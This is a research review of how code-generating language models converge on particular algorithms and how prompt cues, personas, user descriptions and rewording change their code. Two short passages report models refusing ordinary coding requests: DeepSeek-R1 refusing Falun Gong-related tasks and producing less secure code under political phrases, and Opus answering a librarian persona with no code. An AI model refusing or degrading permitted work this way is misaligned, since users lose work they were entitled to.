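Shared training data would also explain why pooling models adds so little. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) lists shared training data, similar designs, and the small number of valid approaches to many contest problems as possible reasons why code from different models looks alike, but does not test them.

The frequency of each method in the training data explains which one a model uses most, but not why the others nearly vanish. If 30% of the solutions in the pretraining data use recursion, the pretrained model should use it about 30% of the time. Much of the further narrowing happens in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

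Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety in answers from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose makers published a copy after each training stage. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks from summarizing to coding. In one branch, the first post-training stage taught the model to imitate about 2.3 million answers written by two other models, and this removed 62% of the variety. In another branch, which drew on more sources, the same stage removed 38%. Turning off the model's written reasoning did not bring the variety back, so the narrowing was already in the model's weights.

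Training a model on more varied examples does not guarantee more varied output. *PRISM* (2026) notes that training on one solution per problem misses many valid ones, and that adding solutions is not enough if training still settles on a dominant one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning does not always narrow the output. The effect depended on the model and the data, and some models ended up more varied than the examples they learned from. The same paper cites evidence that human raters favour typical answers even when the alternatives are equally correct, so training on their ratings also pushes models towards typical answers.

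Code models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, software tests them, and training makes the passing programs more likely. The reward does not include variety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes a loop 70% of the time and recursion 30%, and that its loops pass 95% of the time and its recursive programs 80%. In an idealized version of training, each round multiplies each method's share by e raised to its pass rate, then rescales the shares so they add up to 1. After 20 rounds, the ratio of loops to recursion grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, and recursion falls from 30% to 2%. The overall pass rate rises by only about four percentage points.

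In *Beyond pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in three small open models. The models wrote 200 programs per problem before and after the training, and the researchers compared the programs with JPlag, a code plagiarism detector that ignores changes such as new variable names. Rewarding only correctness reduced variety in 57.2% of 2,745 comparisons and increased it in 36.1%. The average change was small, a drop of 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1.

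Other rewards increased variety. One gave a program credit only if it was the only one in its group of attempts to pass, so repeating a working solution earned nothing. This increased variety in 66.9% of comparisons. Le Bronnec and colleagues also added a penalty for near-duplicates to the correctness reward. On a set of basic Python problems, one of the models trained this way solved 90.0% with a single attempt, compared with 79.1% under the correctness reward alone. When the reward was for variety without correctness, the programs stopped working. JPlag compares the structure of programs, not their algorithms. The programs were also short, so the results may not carry over to large projects.

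Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning reduces variety less than imitation does. Olmo models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average, and those rewarded for passing code tests kept 90% on coding tasks. They also found that much of the loss on code was harmless because it came from wrong answers disappearing. Narrowing among correct answers made up less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval and 38% on the basic Python problems. Jangra and Muresan compared only correct programs, however, so disappearing errors cannot explain the gap they found between models and people.

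### Agreement on the wrong reading

A prompt can leave open what the program should do as well as how it should do it. One task in the MBPP benchmark asks for the largest value in a list that mixes integers, decimal numbers and strings, but does not define "largest" for such a list. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's code returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal, in every trial, while the benchmark's tests expected the largest integer.

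Richter and Papadakis say a task has undergone semantic collapse when all of a model's programs give the same outputs on the same inputs, whatever algorithms they use. They call the collapse detrimental when the shared behaviour is wrong. They drew ten programs per task at temperature 0.8 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B, using the original benchmarks and versions with descriptions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

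The unclear descriptions produced more disagreement between programs on average, but on 50% to 73% of the unclear MBPP tasks, all the programs still behaved the same way and gave no sign of the ambiguity. The programs agreed on a wrong behaviour for 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks with the original descriptions and 23% to 55% with the unclear ones. "Wrong" here means different from what the original tests expect, which a reader of a contradictory description often could not have guessed. The evidence from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, is weaker. The programs agreed on a wrong answer for up to 32% of its tasks, but making the descriptions unclear barely changed the rate, so the difficulty of the problems is the likelier cause.

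Some tools detect unclear requests by generating several programs and asking the user a question when the programs behave differently. They miss the problem when every program makes the same wrong choice. Richter and Papadakis simulated this exchange with GPT-4.1 mini, using a second model that knew the intended program to play the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the questions raised the pass rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% the model reached with the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, all the programs behaved in the same wrong way from the start, so no question came up. Methods that choose a program from the largest group of attempts that behave alike, such as Cho and Wang's, have the same weakness.

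More samples and a higher temperature help somewhat. Raising GPT-4.1 mini's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced detrimental collapse on the original MBPP from 15.1% to 10.3%. Going from 10 to 25 samples reduced it from 11.1% to 8.5%. To be 95% confident that any other reading has a probability below 1%, a user needs 299 programs that all agree, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating that many for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost more than $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Writing one test for the doubtful case is far cheaper, but the user has to notice the doubt first.

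### Programmers who share an assistant

If many programmers accept a model's default, their programs should become more alike. Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested this in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* with 20 students who knew Python. Each student solved two tasks with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4.1, and two without outside help. Each pair had one algorithmic task, with a limit on running time or memory, and one open-ended design task, such as a calendar application.

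The researchers turned the 80 solutions into embeddings and measured the distances between correct solutions to the same question. For algorithmic tasks, solutions written with Copilot were 44.9% closer to one another. For design tasks they were 15% further apart, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and its direction varied across the four design questions. Saghi and colleagues suggest that algorithmic tasks have fewer reasonable solutions, so Copilot's suggestions converge on a few standard ones.

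Copilot also improved the solutions. With it, 32 of 40 solutions were correct and 35 ran. Without it, 18 of 40 were correct and 19 ran. Two researchers counted distinct main ideas by hand and found six among the assisted algorithmic solutions and nine among the unassisted ones, a difference too small to rule out chance.

The 44.9% figure comes from two algorithmic questions, because the random assignment left too few comparable solutions for the other two. In both, the assisted solutions were more alike. Part of the effect could come from style, since one model wrote much of the assisted code, while some unassisted participants handed in pseudocode or plain English. But style alone would probably have made the design solutions more alike too, and they were not. The unassisted participants could not search the web or read documentation, so the study does not show how much less varied assisted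 code is than code by programmers who look things up.

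## Context that names no algorithm

Few real prompts leave a model entirely to its defaults. A coding assistant's prompt may contain cues that name no method, such as a note that the project is a prototype, a library the file already imports, or an instruction from the assistant's maker to act as a senior engineer.

Narula and colleagues ran a large test of such cues and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They collected 46,535 programs across 11 tasks, 19 types of cue and 15 model configurations, some of which were the same model at a different numerical precision. Eight tasks were textbook exercises such as Fibonacci numbers and tree traversal. The other three were closer to everyday software, including a rate limiter, which decides whether a website should accept another request from a user. The cues included roles, project settings, imported libraries, priorities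 such as speed, comment styles, years and meaningless labels. Of the programs, 91.7% passed their tests.

With its cue line, one of the prompts for tree traversal looks roughly like this (the task itself is reworded here):

```
Memory Critical: This runs on embedded devices with very limited RAM. Minimize memory usage.

Write inorder(root), which returns the values in a binary tree from left to right.
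Example: a small tree gives [1, 2, 3].
```

The baseline is the same prompt without the first line:

```
Write inorder(root), which returns the values in a binary tree from left to right.
Example: a small tree gives [1, 2, 3].
```

### Priorities, project settings and imports

The earlier example of a steering effect counted only the recursive programs for this task. The full results also show which approaches the other programs used. Each row covers 35 programs, all of which passed the tests.

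| Cue | Recursion | Explicit stack | Morris traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0% |
| None | 54.3% | 45.7% | 0% |
| Correctness | 31.4% | 68.6% | 0% |
| Speed | 0% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Memory | 0% | 34.3% | 65.7% |

The changes make sense because Morris traversal needs no stack, which suits a device with little memory, and the recursive version is the shortest to read. Whoever wrote "memory critical" would probably be happy with the result. Such a line becomes a problem when it is left over from another part of the project.

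In a second task, the model had to write a function that evaluates an arithmetic expression given as text, so that `2+3*4` returns 14. One proper solution is recursive descent, which uses a function for each level of operator priority. Another is the shunting-yard algorithm, which keeps waiting operators on a stack. Python's built-in `eval` function is a shortcut, but it runs any text as code, so text from a stranger could contain a command that deletes files.

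| Project setting in the prompt | `eval` | Recursive descent | Shunting-yard | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 69.7% | 30.3% | 0% | 97.1% |
| None | 13.8% | 37.9% | 48.3% | 68.6% |
| Production | 14.7% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 80.0% |
| Teaching | 8.6% | 25.7% | 65.7% | 60.0% |
| Interview | 6.1% | 54.5% | 39.4% | 62.9% |

Most of the 64-point gap between "prototype" and "interview" comes from "prototype", which raised the use of `eval` by 56 points over the baseline. "Production" did not reduce it. The failures on this task more likely came from hand-written parsers than from `eval`. Narula and colleagues blame `eval` for the low pass rate, but the prompt that produced the most `eval` also had by far the highest pass rate. A developer who judged these programs only by their tests would therefore prefer the unsafe ones that use `eval`.

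The rate limiter had to allow a request only if the number of earlier requests within a given time window was below a limit. Without a cue, 90.0% of the classified programs used a sliding window, which keeps a queue of recent request times and drops old ones. With the memory cue, only 3.6% did, while 71.4% used bucketed counters, which store one count for each slice of time instead of the time of each request. This saves memory but makes the count approximate near the edge of the window, which probably explains why only 4 of 35 programs passed with the cue, compared with 15 of 22 without it.

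The memory cue also lowered the pass rate on a third task, computing the sum of every run of k neighbouring numbers in a list, from 91.4% to 25.7%. The share of programs with a sliding window fell only from 85.7% to 80.6%, so something else in the code must have changed that the family labels don't capture.

Imports can have an equally large effect. When the prompt for the Fibonacci task imported `functools`, the Python library that contains the memoization tool `lru_cache`, 82.9% of programs used memoized recursion, compared with 17.1% without the import. This import comes close to naming the method, because `lru_cache` is the library's best-known tool. But in a real file, the import may be there for a different function.

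To see whether such shifts also occur on a standard benchmark, Narula and colleagues gave three models four HumanEval problems that allow several methods. The method depended on the cue in 5 of the 12 combinations of problem and model. One problem asks for all prime numbers below n. With a performance cue, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out multiples, in all five runs. With a readability cue, it wrote code that tests each number for divisors in all five. Its pass rate was 100% with both cues.

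### Team names and random codes

Narula and colleagues also inserted team names, project names, colours, and random codes such as `id_58291`, which have no bearing on the choice of method. On the five models they used online, they compared the effect of these cues with that of roles, settings, imports and priorities, which have some bearing. They again measured the gap between a family's largest and smallest share.

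| | Cues with relevant meaning | Irrelevant cues |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, task and cue type | 220 | 110 |
| Average gap | 67.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Median gap | 100 points | 0 points |
| Combinations with a gap above 15 points | 77.7% | 48.2% |

The average gap of 26 points for a team name or a colour is weak evidence that such cues matter. The median was 0, so at least half of the combinations did not change at all, and the gap in the other half must have averaged about 54 points. Chance produces roughly that gap when a model alternates between two methods and a researcher compares ten cues with five runs each, as the calculation for this measure showed. Chance could also widen the gap more for irrelevant cues than for relevant ones, because the irrelevant types had nine and ten versions each, including the prompt without a cue, while the relevant types had five or six.

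In this part of the experiment, about 35% of the Fibonacci programs used two variables when the prompt had no cue. With a random code in the prompt, 68% to 84% did, whichever code it was. The codes had nothing in common except their presence, so an extra line of any kind may have pushed the models towards the conventional two-variable solution.

The researchers also tested whether the meaning of a cue matters or its typography. They told the models in several ways that the Fibonacci function had to be fast, including a version in capitals with exclamation marks. Each version covered 35 programs:

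| Wording of the speed cue | Matrix exponentiation | Two variables |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.7% |
| "Performance sensitive" | 17.1% | 60.0% |
| "Time critical", in capitals | 14.3% | 62.9% |
| "Time critical", in code style | 14.7% | 44.1% |
| "Time critical", in natural language | 40.6% | 34.4% |

Every version led to some programs that used matrix exponentiation, so the meaning clearly matters. Narula and colleagues conclude that the surface form adds almost nothing. The result for the version in capitals fits that conclusion, but the natural-language version produced nearly three times as many matrix programs as the one in capitals. The difference is 26 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 47. It could still be partly luck, since it is one of several comparisons, but there is too little data to rule out an effect of wording.

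### Telling the model it is an expert

Many people start a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert. In the Fibonacci task, this changed the program and sometimes broke it:

| Role in the prompt | Matrix exponentiation | Two variables | Memoized recursion | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.7% | 28.6% | 100% |
| Junior developer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Senior engineer | 0% | 91.4% | 5.7% | 100% |
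| Competitive programmer | 31.4% | 40.0% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Computer science professor | 42.9% | 14.3% | 0% | 80.0% |

The junior developer prompt produced the better code for most purposes, a short loop that always worked. But the professor prompt also included a preference for algorithms with proven bounds, and the junior developer prompt included one for simple approaches, so part of the effect may come from these preferences.

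Seven of the 35 programs written under the professor role failed. GPT-5 failed the tests in all five of its runs, four of which attempted matrix exponentiation. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same method in every run and always passed. The other 14 configurations together failed only twice in 30 runs, so the 80% pass rate reflects GPT-5's failures more than the effect of the professor role.

Across all prompts for this task, 17 matrix programs failed, and 15 of them gave wrong answers for the smallest inputs, where n is at most 2. Repeated squaring, the hard part of the method, was usually correct. When the prompt named matrix exponentiation directly, GPT-5 wrote a correct program in all five runs.

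A role can also conflict with a stated priority, as when a prompt tells the model to act as a junior developer and asks for maximum speed. In four of seven such conflicts, the model used the method it favoured when given only the priority, and in one it used the method it favoured when given only the role.

In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on twelve tasks in Python and TypeScript. They gave each task with no role or with the detailed life story of a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer or a research librarian, and ran every combination five times. They wrote down their hypotheses before collecting any data, and measured tests passed and length rather than algorithms.

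Neither engineer improved the code. With the minimalist, Opus wrote 30% less text and its average test score fell from 0.92 to 0.90. With the thorough one, it wrote 16% more and scored 0.87. An improvement would have been hard to see, because both models already scored above 0.9 without a role. In the minimalist's story, his code is usually shorter than his colleagues', which may be why the answers were shorter.

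The librarian story was a control, similar in length to the others but without any engineering. In 55 of 60 responses, Opus included an in-character disclaimer, such as pointing out that it was a librarian, and 12 responses contained no code. Its score fell from 0.92 to 0.67. The 12 responses without code would by themselves lower it only to about 0.74, so some of the code Opus did write was also worse. GPT-5.5 wrote the code and scored 0.95, against 0.97 without a role. Salomon and colleagues, who work at a security company, defined and counted the disclaimers only after noticing them, and they tested a single librarian role, so the result needs repeating.

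*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar drawback on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers out of ten. Long expert roles helped in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information, but lowered the coding score by 0.65 points.

### How much weight the cue experiments can bear

The Invisible Lottery study's figure of "up to 100 percentage points" is a maximum. It compares the two most extreme cues for one combination of model, task and cue type. Over all 930 such combinations on the online models, the median gap was 40 points and the average 50. Even these figures overestimate the effect of one added line, because chance inflates the gap and most combinations had only five runs per cue.

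The problem is worse for the models run locally. Each cue was run only once, so a family's share is either 0% or 100%, and every gap is either 0 or 100 points. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B had an average gap of 49.7 points, so at least one cue led to a different method in about half of the combinations. The average rose to 64.7 points at temperature 1.0. Narula and colleagues take this as a sign that the cues still work at higher temperatures, but more random variation would also raise the average.

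Almost every type of cue in the study had its own baseline without a cue, so several batches of Fibonacci programs came from what should be the same prompt. Memoized recursion made up 17.1%, 25.7% and 28.6% of the programs in three of these batches. This suggests that pooled results of 35 programs can differ by around 10 points from noise alone.

Some labels also look wrong. In a stress test, the researchers ran the Fibonacci programs for n = 36 and stopped them after one second. Of the programs labelled naive recursion, 92% finished in time, whereas half of those labelled memoized recursion failed. The opposite should happen, because naive recursion needs 48 million calls, which usually take Python several seconds. The classifier probably confused the two kinds of recursion in many cases. This doesn't affect the shares of matrix or two-variable programs much, but it casts doubt on findings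 such as Gemini 3 Flash writing naive recursion under the professor role.

The study's best evidence is a smaller check with 20 runs per prompt on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Both models wrote recursive tree traversals in all 20 runs without a cue and Morris traversals in all 20 with the memory cue, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. Claude wrote the matrix program in all 20 runs with the professor role and the two-variable loop in all 20 without a role. GPT-4o wrote the loop every time with both prompts, which contradicted its earlier runs. The check covered only two tasks, both with cues of relevant meaning, and didn't test team names or random codes.

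So a clear cue about memory or expertise can completely change the method some models use. With one prompt that combined an interview setting and a need for speed, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mostly wrote the two-variable Fibonacci loop, while Gemini 3 Flash mostly wrote memoized recursion, GLM-4.7 a program labelled naive recursion, and Claude Sonnet 4 the matrix version. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody has repeated the experiment on their successors. Each cue was also a single clear line at the top of a short prompt, whereas a real project contains many weaker hints that may cancel out.

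### Three possible explanations

Narula and colleagues offer three hypotheses about why the cues work. The first, retrieval by analogy, is that embedded devices appear near memory-saving code in the model's training text, and professors near matrix algebra, so mentioning one makes the other more likely. The second, constraint propagation, is that the model treats a remark about time or memory as a requirement, which narrows each later choice. The third, style anchoring, is that the look of the prompt, such as terse or heavily documented code, makes the model more likely to use algorithms that usually accompany that style.

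The directions of the shifts fit the first two explanations. Speed cues led to faster algorithms and memory cues to ones that use less memory in nearly every case, with one exception of 5 points on the moving sums. The experiment with capitals and exclamation marks also fits both explanations, but it can't distinguish between them, because under either one a model would write more matrix programs for a "time critical" task. The effect of the random codes is hard to explain under any of the three, because a code like `id_58291` belongs to no field, sets no limit and has hardly any style.

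Nobody has tested any of these explanations causally. One method would be activation patching, in which researchers record the model's internal values on a prompt with the cue, copy some of them into a run without it, and see whether the method in the code changes. If copying the values recorded at the words "limited RAM" made the model write a Morris traversal, that would show where the cue acts. The token probabilities measured for the professor role show only that the cue affects the model's calculations, as any text in the prompt does.

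### Industries and political references

Evidence is mixed on whether irrelevant context also affects how secure the code is. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) asked six models for code in nine areas where security mistakes are common, such as loading saved data or running system commands. Some prompts were neutral, and others were set in one of eight industries, including nuclear power and healthcare. Two programs that search code for known weaknesses flagged 14.0% of the neutral programs and 11.4% of the industry ones, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.24). No single industry stood out.

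The industry prompts also changed the tasks, for example by dropping the worked example. In a cleaner comparison, where only the terms changed and "database" became "patient DB", the rate was 13.2%. Differences between models were larger and more consistent, with rates from 11.6% to 16.1% among those that always answered with code. The test could miss a small effect because it had only 235 neutral programs and the scanners overlook a lot. The scanners flagged nothing in six areas, but Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran read 90 programs from those areas and found 24 vulnerable.

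Politically charged context may make generated code less secure. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model. The researchers added phrases such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet" to the system instructions and asked for code on 50 unrelated tasks. The share of programs with severe weaknesses was 19% without such phrases and 27.2% with the one about Tibet.

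CrowdStrike ran each task five times in each of 121 settings, producing 250 programs per setting. If the true rate were 19% everywhere, the worst of the 121 settings would still reach about 25% by luck, so 27.2% is less striking than it looks alone. The company reports significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but did not state whether it corrected for the number of tests. A language model judged the code and matched a human's verdict on 91% of 85 samples. More telling, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike guesses that training for political conformity taught the model negative associations with these words.

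### Details about the person asking

Assistants with a memory may know a user's nationality, gender or experience. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested whether these details change the code a model writes. Their prompts described the developer the model was helping, without asking the model to play that person. The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders (woman, man and non-binary) and two levels of experience (one year and seven years). A neutral 19th prompt described nobody. The researchers gave both Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, each with all 19 prompts.

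Gemini's answers or reasoning contained a greeting linked to the description of the developer, such as "Olá" or "Namaste", in 65.6% of cases, and referred to the developer's experience in 53.0%. About a third contained text in the developer's native language, although the prompts were in English. These references were less common on harder problems. GPT-OSS often mentioned nationality in its reasoning but rarely in its answers, and almost never used a greeting.

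The effects on correctness went in opposite directions:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the neutral prompt | 67.6% | 36.7% |
| Solved with a description, on average | 66.0% | 41.2% |
| Change for individual descriptions | −3.6 to −0.2 points | +3.4 to +5.7 points |
| Significant changes after correction | 1 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

For Gemini, the only significant drop was for the Indian non-binary junior developer, at 3.6 points. All 18 descriptions scored below the neutral prompt, which looks systematic, but they were all compared with the same neutral run. If that run happened to score high, every description would look worse. The description with the smallest drop, a Spanish senior man, led to almost the same total as the neutral prompt, yet the two runs disagreed on about 112 of the 1,055 problems. If that disagreement is all chance, a single run typically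 varies by about 0.7 points, so an average drop of 1.5 points is suggestive at best. A second neutral run would have helped, but Gupta and colleagues used one run per prompt because a pilot on 30 problems had shown no systematic differences between runs.

The gain for GPT-OSS is even less certain. The model often ran out of room while reasoning, so Gupta and colleagues excluded 3,928 of its 20,045 answers. The neutral prompt had the most exclusions, 275, compared with about 203 for the average description. The reported pass rates are shares of all 1,055 problems, so a missing answer counts as a failure. Among finished answers, about 50% were correct with the neutral prompt and about 51% with the descriptions. Most of the gain therefore reflects how often the model finished. The descriptions may have made it finish more often, or the researchers' repeated attempts may have recovered more of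 those answers.

The largest effect was on Gemini's maintainability index, a score that falls as code gets longer and more complicated. The index was 75.6 for the neutral prompt and lower for all 18 descriptions. It was 65.8 for Spanish junior women, and it fell more for juniors than for seniors in every group. The paper's results class the drops for junior developers as medium or large, though its abstract calls these effects negligible. Gemini may have written longer, more explanatory code for beginners, which some of them might welcome. GPT-OSS showed no significant change in the index, and neither model's code became clearly more or less secure.

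Gupta and colleagues chose, from five candidates, the wording of the descriptions that made the models refer to the person most often, so a profile stored in an assistant's memory might have less effect. They also did not sort the programs by algorithm, so a solution for a junior developer in Brazil could have a Portuguese greeting and more comments but use the same algorithm as a solution written for no particular person.

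## Describing the same task in other words or in more detail

People also reword a task specification, leave out a detail or add an example without meaning to change the task. Studies of these changes mostly measure pass rates and seldom record which algorithm a program uses.

In *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022) asked GitHub Copilot for a function that returns the largest even number between x and y, or −1 if there is none. Copilot's program returned the smallest even number instead. When the researchers added "Write a quick algorithm to solve this problem" to the end of the description, the new program was correct. When they also removed the worked examples, the result was wrong again. The added sentence contains no information about the task, but with only one program per prompt, the difference could be due to chance.

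Döderlein and colleagues then varied descriptions and temperatures across 446 problems. With the best description and temperature for each problem, Codex solved 79.27% of problems with one attempt each, compared with 22.44% at its default settings. The best settings differed from problem to problem, so a programmer would have had to know them in advance.

Later studies measured how much paraphrasing a prompt harms the resulting code. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass rates fell substantially in the 2023 study ReCode, which made more than 30 kinds of changes that keep a prompt's meaning, such as renaming variables and reformatting the description. Another study, NLPerturbator, imitated 18 kinds of variation from real developers' prompts and found drops of up to 21.2%. Akli and colleagues object that all these studies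 used benchmarks with very short task descriptions.

### Short and full descriptions

Akli and colleagues tested 10 models, from CodeLlama 7B to GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on two benchmarks to find out whether longer descriptions protect against poor wording. HumanEval's descriptions average 231 characters. The 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench are much more detailed, with a long description, the allowed range of each input, the input and output format, and several explained examples.

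GPT-5 mini rewrote the descriptions in three ways. It swapped precise words and names for vaguer ones, deleted one explicit requirement, or added typing and formatting errors. Each model then wrote one program per prompt at temperature 0. The table gives the average change in the pass rate, in percentage points:

| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
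| One requirement deleted | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Typing and formatting errors | about −1 | −0.4 |

Akli and colleagues explain the contrast by the redundancy of full descriptions, which often contain the same requirement in more than one place. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers of which no two add up to k. The rewriting deleted "distinct positive". Read literally, the new version would accept five ones for n = 5 and k = 4, with a sum of 5. But the prompt still contained the example for these values, whose answer is 18, from 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6, and a model can recover the missing condition from it.

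The models' attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, are consistent with this. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of the attention went to the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% went to the examples and the input/output format. This is weak support, because attention weights are only a rough guide to what decides a model's output.

Other differences between the benchmarks also contribute. Most of the models solved under a third of the LiveCodeBench problems, and CodeLlama 7B solved only 8.1%, so it could not have lost 12 points. HumanEval is also older, and 8% to 18% of it overlaps with common training datasets. A familiar function name may be enough for a model to recall a solution from training. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6.7 points on HumanEval with vaguer words and names, but none when the original function name was kept. StarCoder2 15B, however, lost 11.6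 points, 11.0 of them because of the wording of the description.

### Gains and losses on individual tasks

Because an average change near zero can hide gains and losses that cancel out, Akli and colleagues counted the tasks whose result changed. On HumanEval, vaguer wording broke 195 solutions across the ten models and fixed 79. On LiveCodeBench, it broke about 430 and fixed 411. Averaged over the models, the ratio of fixes to breakages was 0.40 on HumanEval and 0.99 on LiveCodeBench.

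Deleting a requirement gave average ratios of fixes to breakages of 0.20 and 0.89. StarCoder2 15B raised the second average with its ratio of 2.0. The ten models together had 294 fixes and 387 breakages on LiveCodeBench, a ratio of 0.76, so deleting a requirement still did some harm there.

Akli and colleagues conclude that vague wording really does help on some tasks and hurt on others, but chance alone would produce the same balance of gains and losses. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p under either wording. The probability that it passes with the original and fails with the new version is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so the expected ratio of gains to losses is 1. These chance differences can occur even at temperature 0, because any rewording can tip a near-tie between two tokens either way.

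The researchers looked for tasks on which several models improved, since those improvements are less likely to be due to chance. At least two models went from failing to passing on 69 LiveCodeBench tasks when the wording was vaguer, and on 27 when a requirement was deleted. If each model's improvements had fallen on random tasks, the numbers would have been about 58 and 31, so the overlap is close to what chance would produce. Three or more models improved on 15 tasks under the vaguer wording, where chance would give about six. The original wording may have made some of these tasks harder, but results also change more easily on tasks of medium difficulty than on very easy or very hard ones.

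### Words that trigger a memorised solution

One of the fixes shows what a harmful line in a description might look like. A LiveCodeBench problem gives the lengths of the roads between a number of cities and asks for the shortest trip that visits every city. The roads form no loops, so there is only one route between any two cities. A trip that returns to its starting point must use every road twice. A trip that may end elsewhere saves the way back, and it saves the most if it starts and ends at the two cities that are farthest apart. The answer is therefore

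2 × (total length of all roads) − (longest route between two cities)

For three roads of length 2, 3 and 4 that meet in one city, the total is 9 and the longest route is 3 + 4 = 7, so the shortest trip is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11.

With the original description, Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest route. In this example that gives 18 − 4 = 14, and the formula is right only when there is one road. The description also had a line limiting each road's length to 10⁹. When the rewriting deleted that line, the model wrote a correct program, which searched for the city farthest from an arbitrary starting city, then searched again from there to find the longest route.

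Akli and colleagues think the large bound, together with a warning about overflow in the examples, led the model to recall a shortcut it had memorised for a different problem. They call such words retrieval cues. These cues are part of the task specification, unlike those in the previous section.

In a second example, a traveller moves along a chain of countries, exchanging each country's money for the next's, and the task is to end up with as much of the last currency as possible. The program for the original prompt started with the last exchange and worked backwards, so money gained early in the chain never reached the end, and the program returned 3 instead of 5. When the rewritten prompt used "resource" for "currency" and "entities" for "countries", the program worked forwards and was correct. The researchers suggest that "currency" evokes financial conversions, which people often work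 out in reverse.

They also sorted all of Claude Sonnet 4's 54 fixes after a deleted requirement by their likely cause:

| Effect of the deleted line, according to Akli and colleagues | Fixes |
|---|---|
| It led the program to read its input in the wrong format | 21 |
| It led to a wrong algorithm | 19 |
| It led to a faster method with a bug | 9 |
| No clear link, or another cause | 5 |

About half of the fixes involved a different method. In the largest group, the original algorithm was already correct. Among 52 fixes under vaguer wording for a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the most common explanations were renamed variables and more general nouns, such as "network" for "graph", with 14 fixes each.

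These explanations are plausible, but someone who already knows that a program improved can find a reason in almost any deleted line. The link between a limit on road length and the wrong formula is particularly weak. Akli and colleagues worked out causes only for the fixes, so we can't tell whether the loss of helpful words would explain the breakages just as convincingly. They describe the study as a source of hypotheses. A direct test would generate many programs with and without the suspect line and compare the effect with that of deleting another line from the same problem.

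### Which details help

For beginning programmers, missing information is a much bigger problem than clumsy wording. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance Beats Style*, analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw a function's name and a few test cases, described the function in words, and could try again if the generated code failed.

One task was to compute a shopping bill from a list of items and a tax rate. A student correctly explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add them up and apply the tax. For six eggs at 0.99, one carton of milk at 1.49 and two loaves at 3.50, with 7% tax, this gives 15.4401, but the correct answer in the test was 15.44. The student added that the result should have two decimal places, and the model's next program passed.

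Lucchetti and colleagues listed the pieces of information that each task required and checked which ones were in each prompt. Students' final prompts succeeded 90% of the time when they contained every piece and 29% of the time when at least one was missing. The students had used an old OpenAI model, but on GPT-4o the same prompts still had pass rates of 86% and 46%. Some of the gap comes from the method, because the researchers drew up the lists partly by looking at what successful prompts contained. Still, students who kept getting the same wrong result mostly reworded their prompts, and most of those who got past it did so by adding information.

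To test the wording separately, the researchers replaced technical terms in 953 prompts with other terms that students use, one term at a time, and had three models write 200 programs for each prompt. Most of the 65 replacements had little or no effect. Replacing an unusual term with the standard one never reliably improved the pass rate. Most of the replacements that lowered the pass rate for all three models changed the meaning of the prompt, such as replacing "return" with "print" or "display", or "list" with "set", which is a different data structure in Python.

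Some kinds of information help more than others. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) took 221 functions from real Python projects and tried all 32 combinations of five additions to their descriptions. The additions were two input-output examples, an instruction to think step by step, the role of a careful developer, the function's signature (its name and parameters), and a list of available packages. Three models answered every prompt three times.

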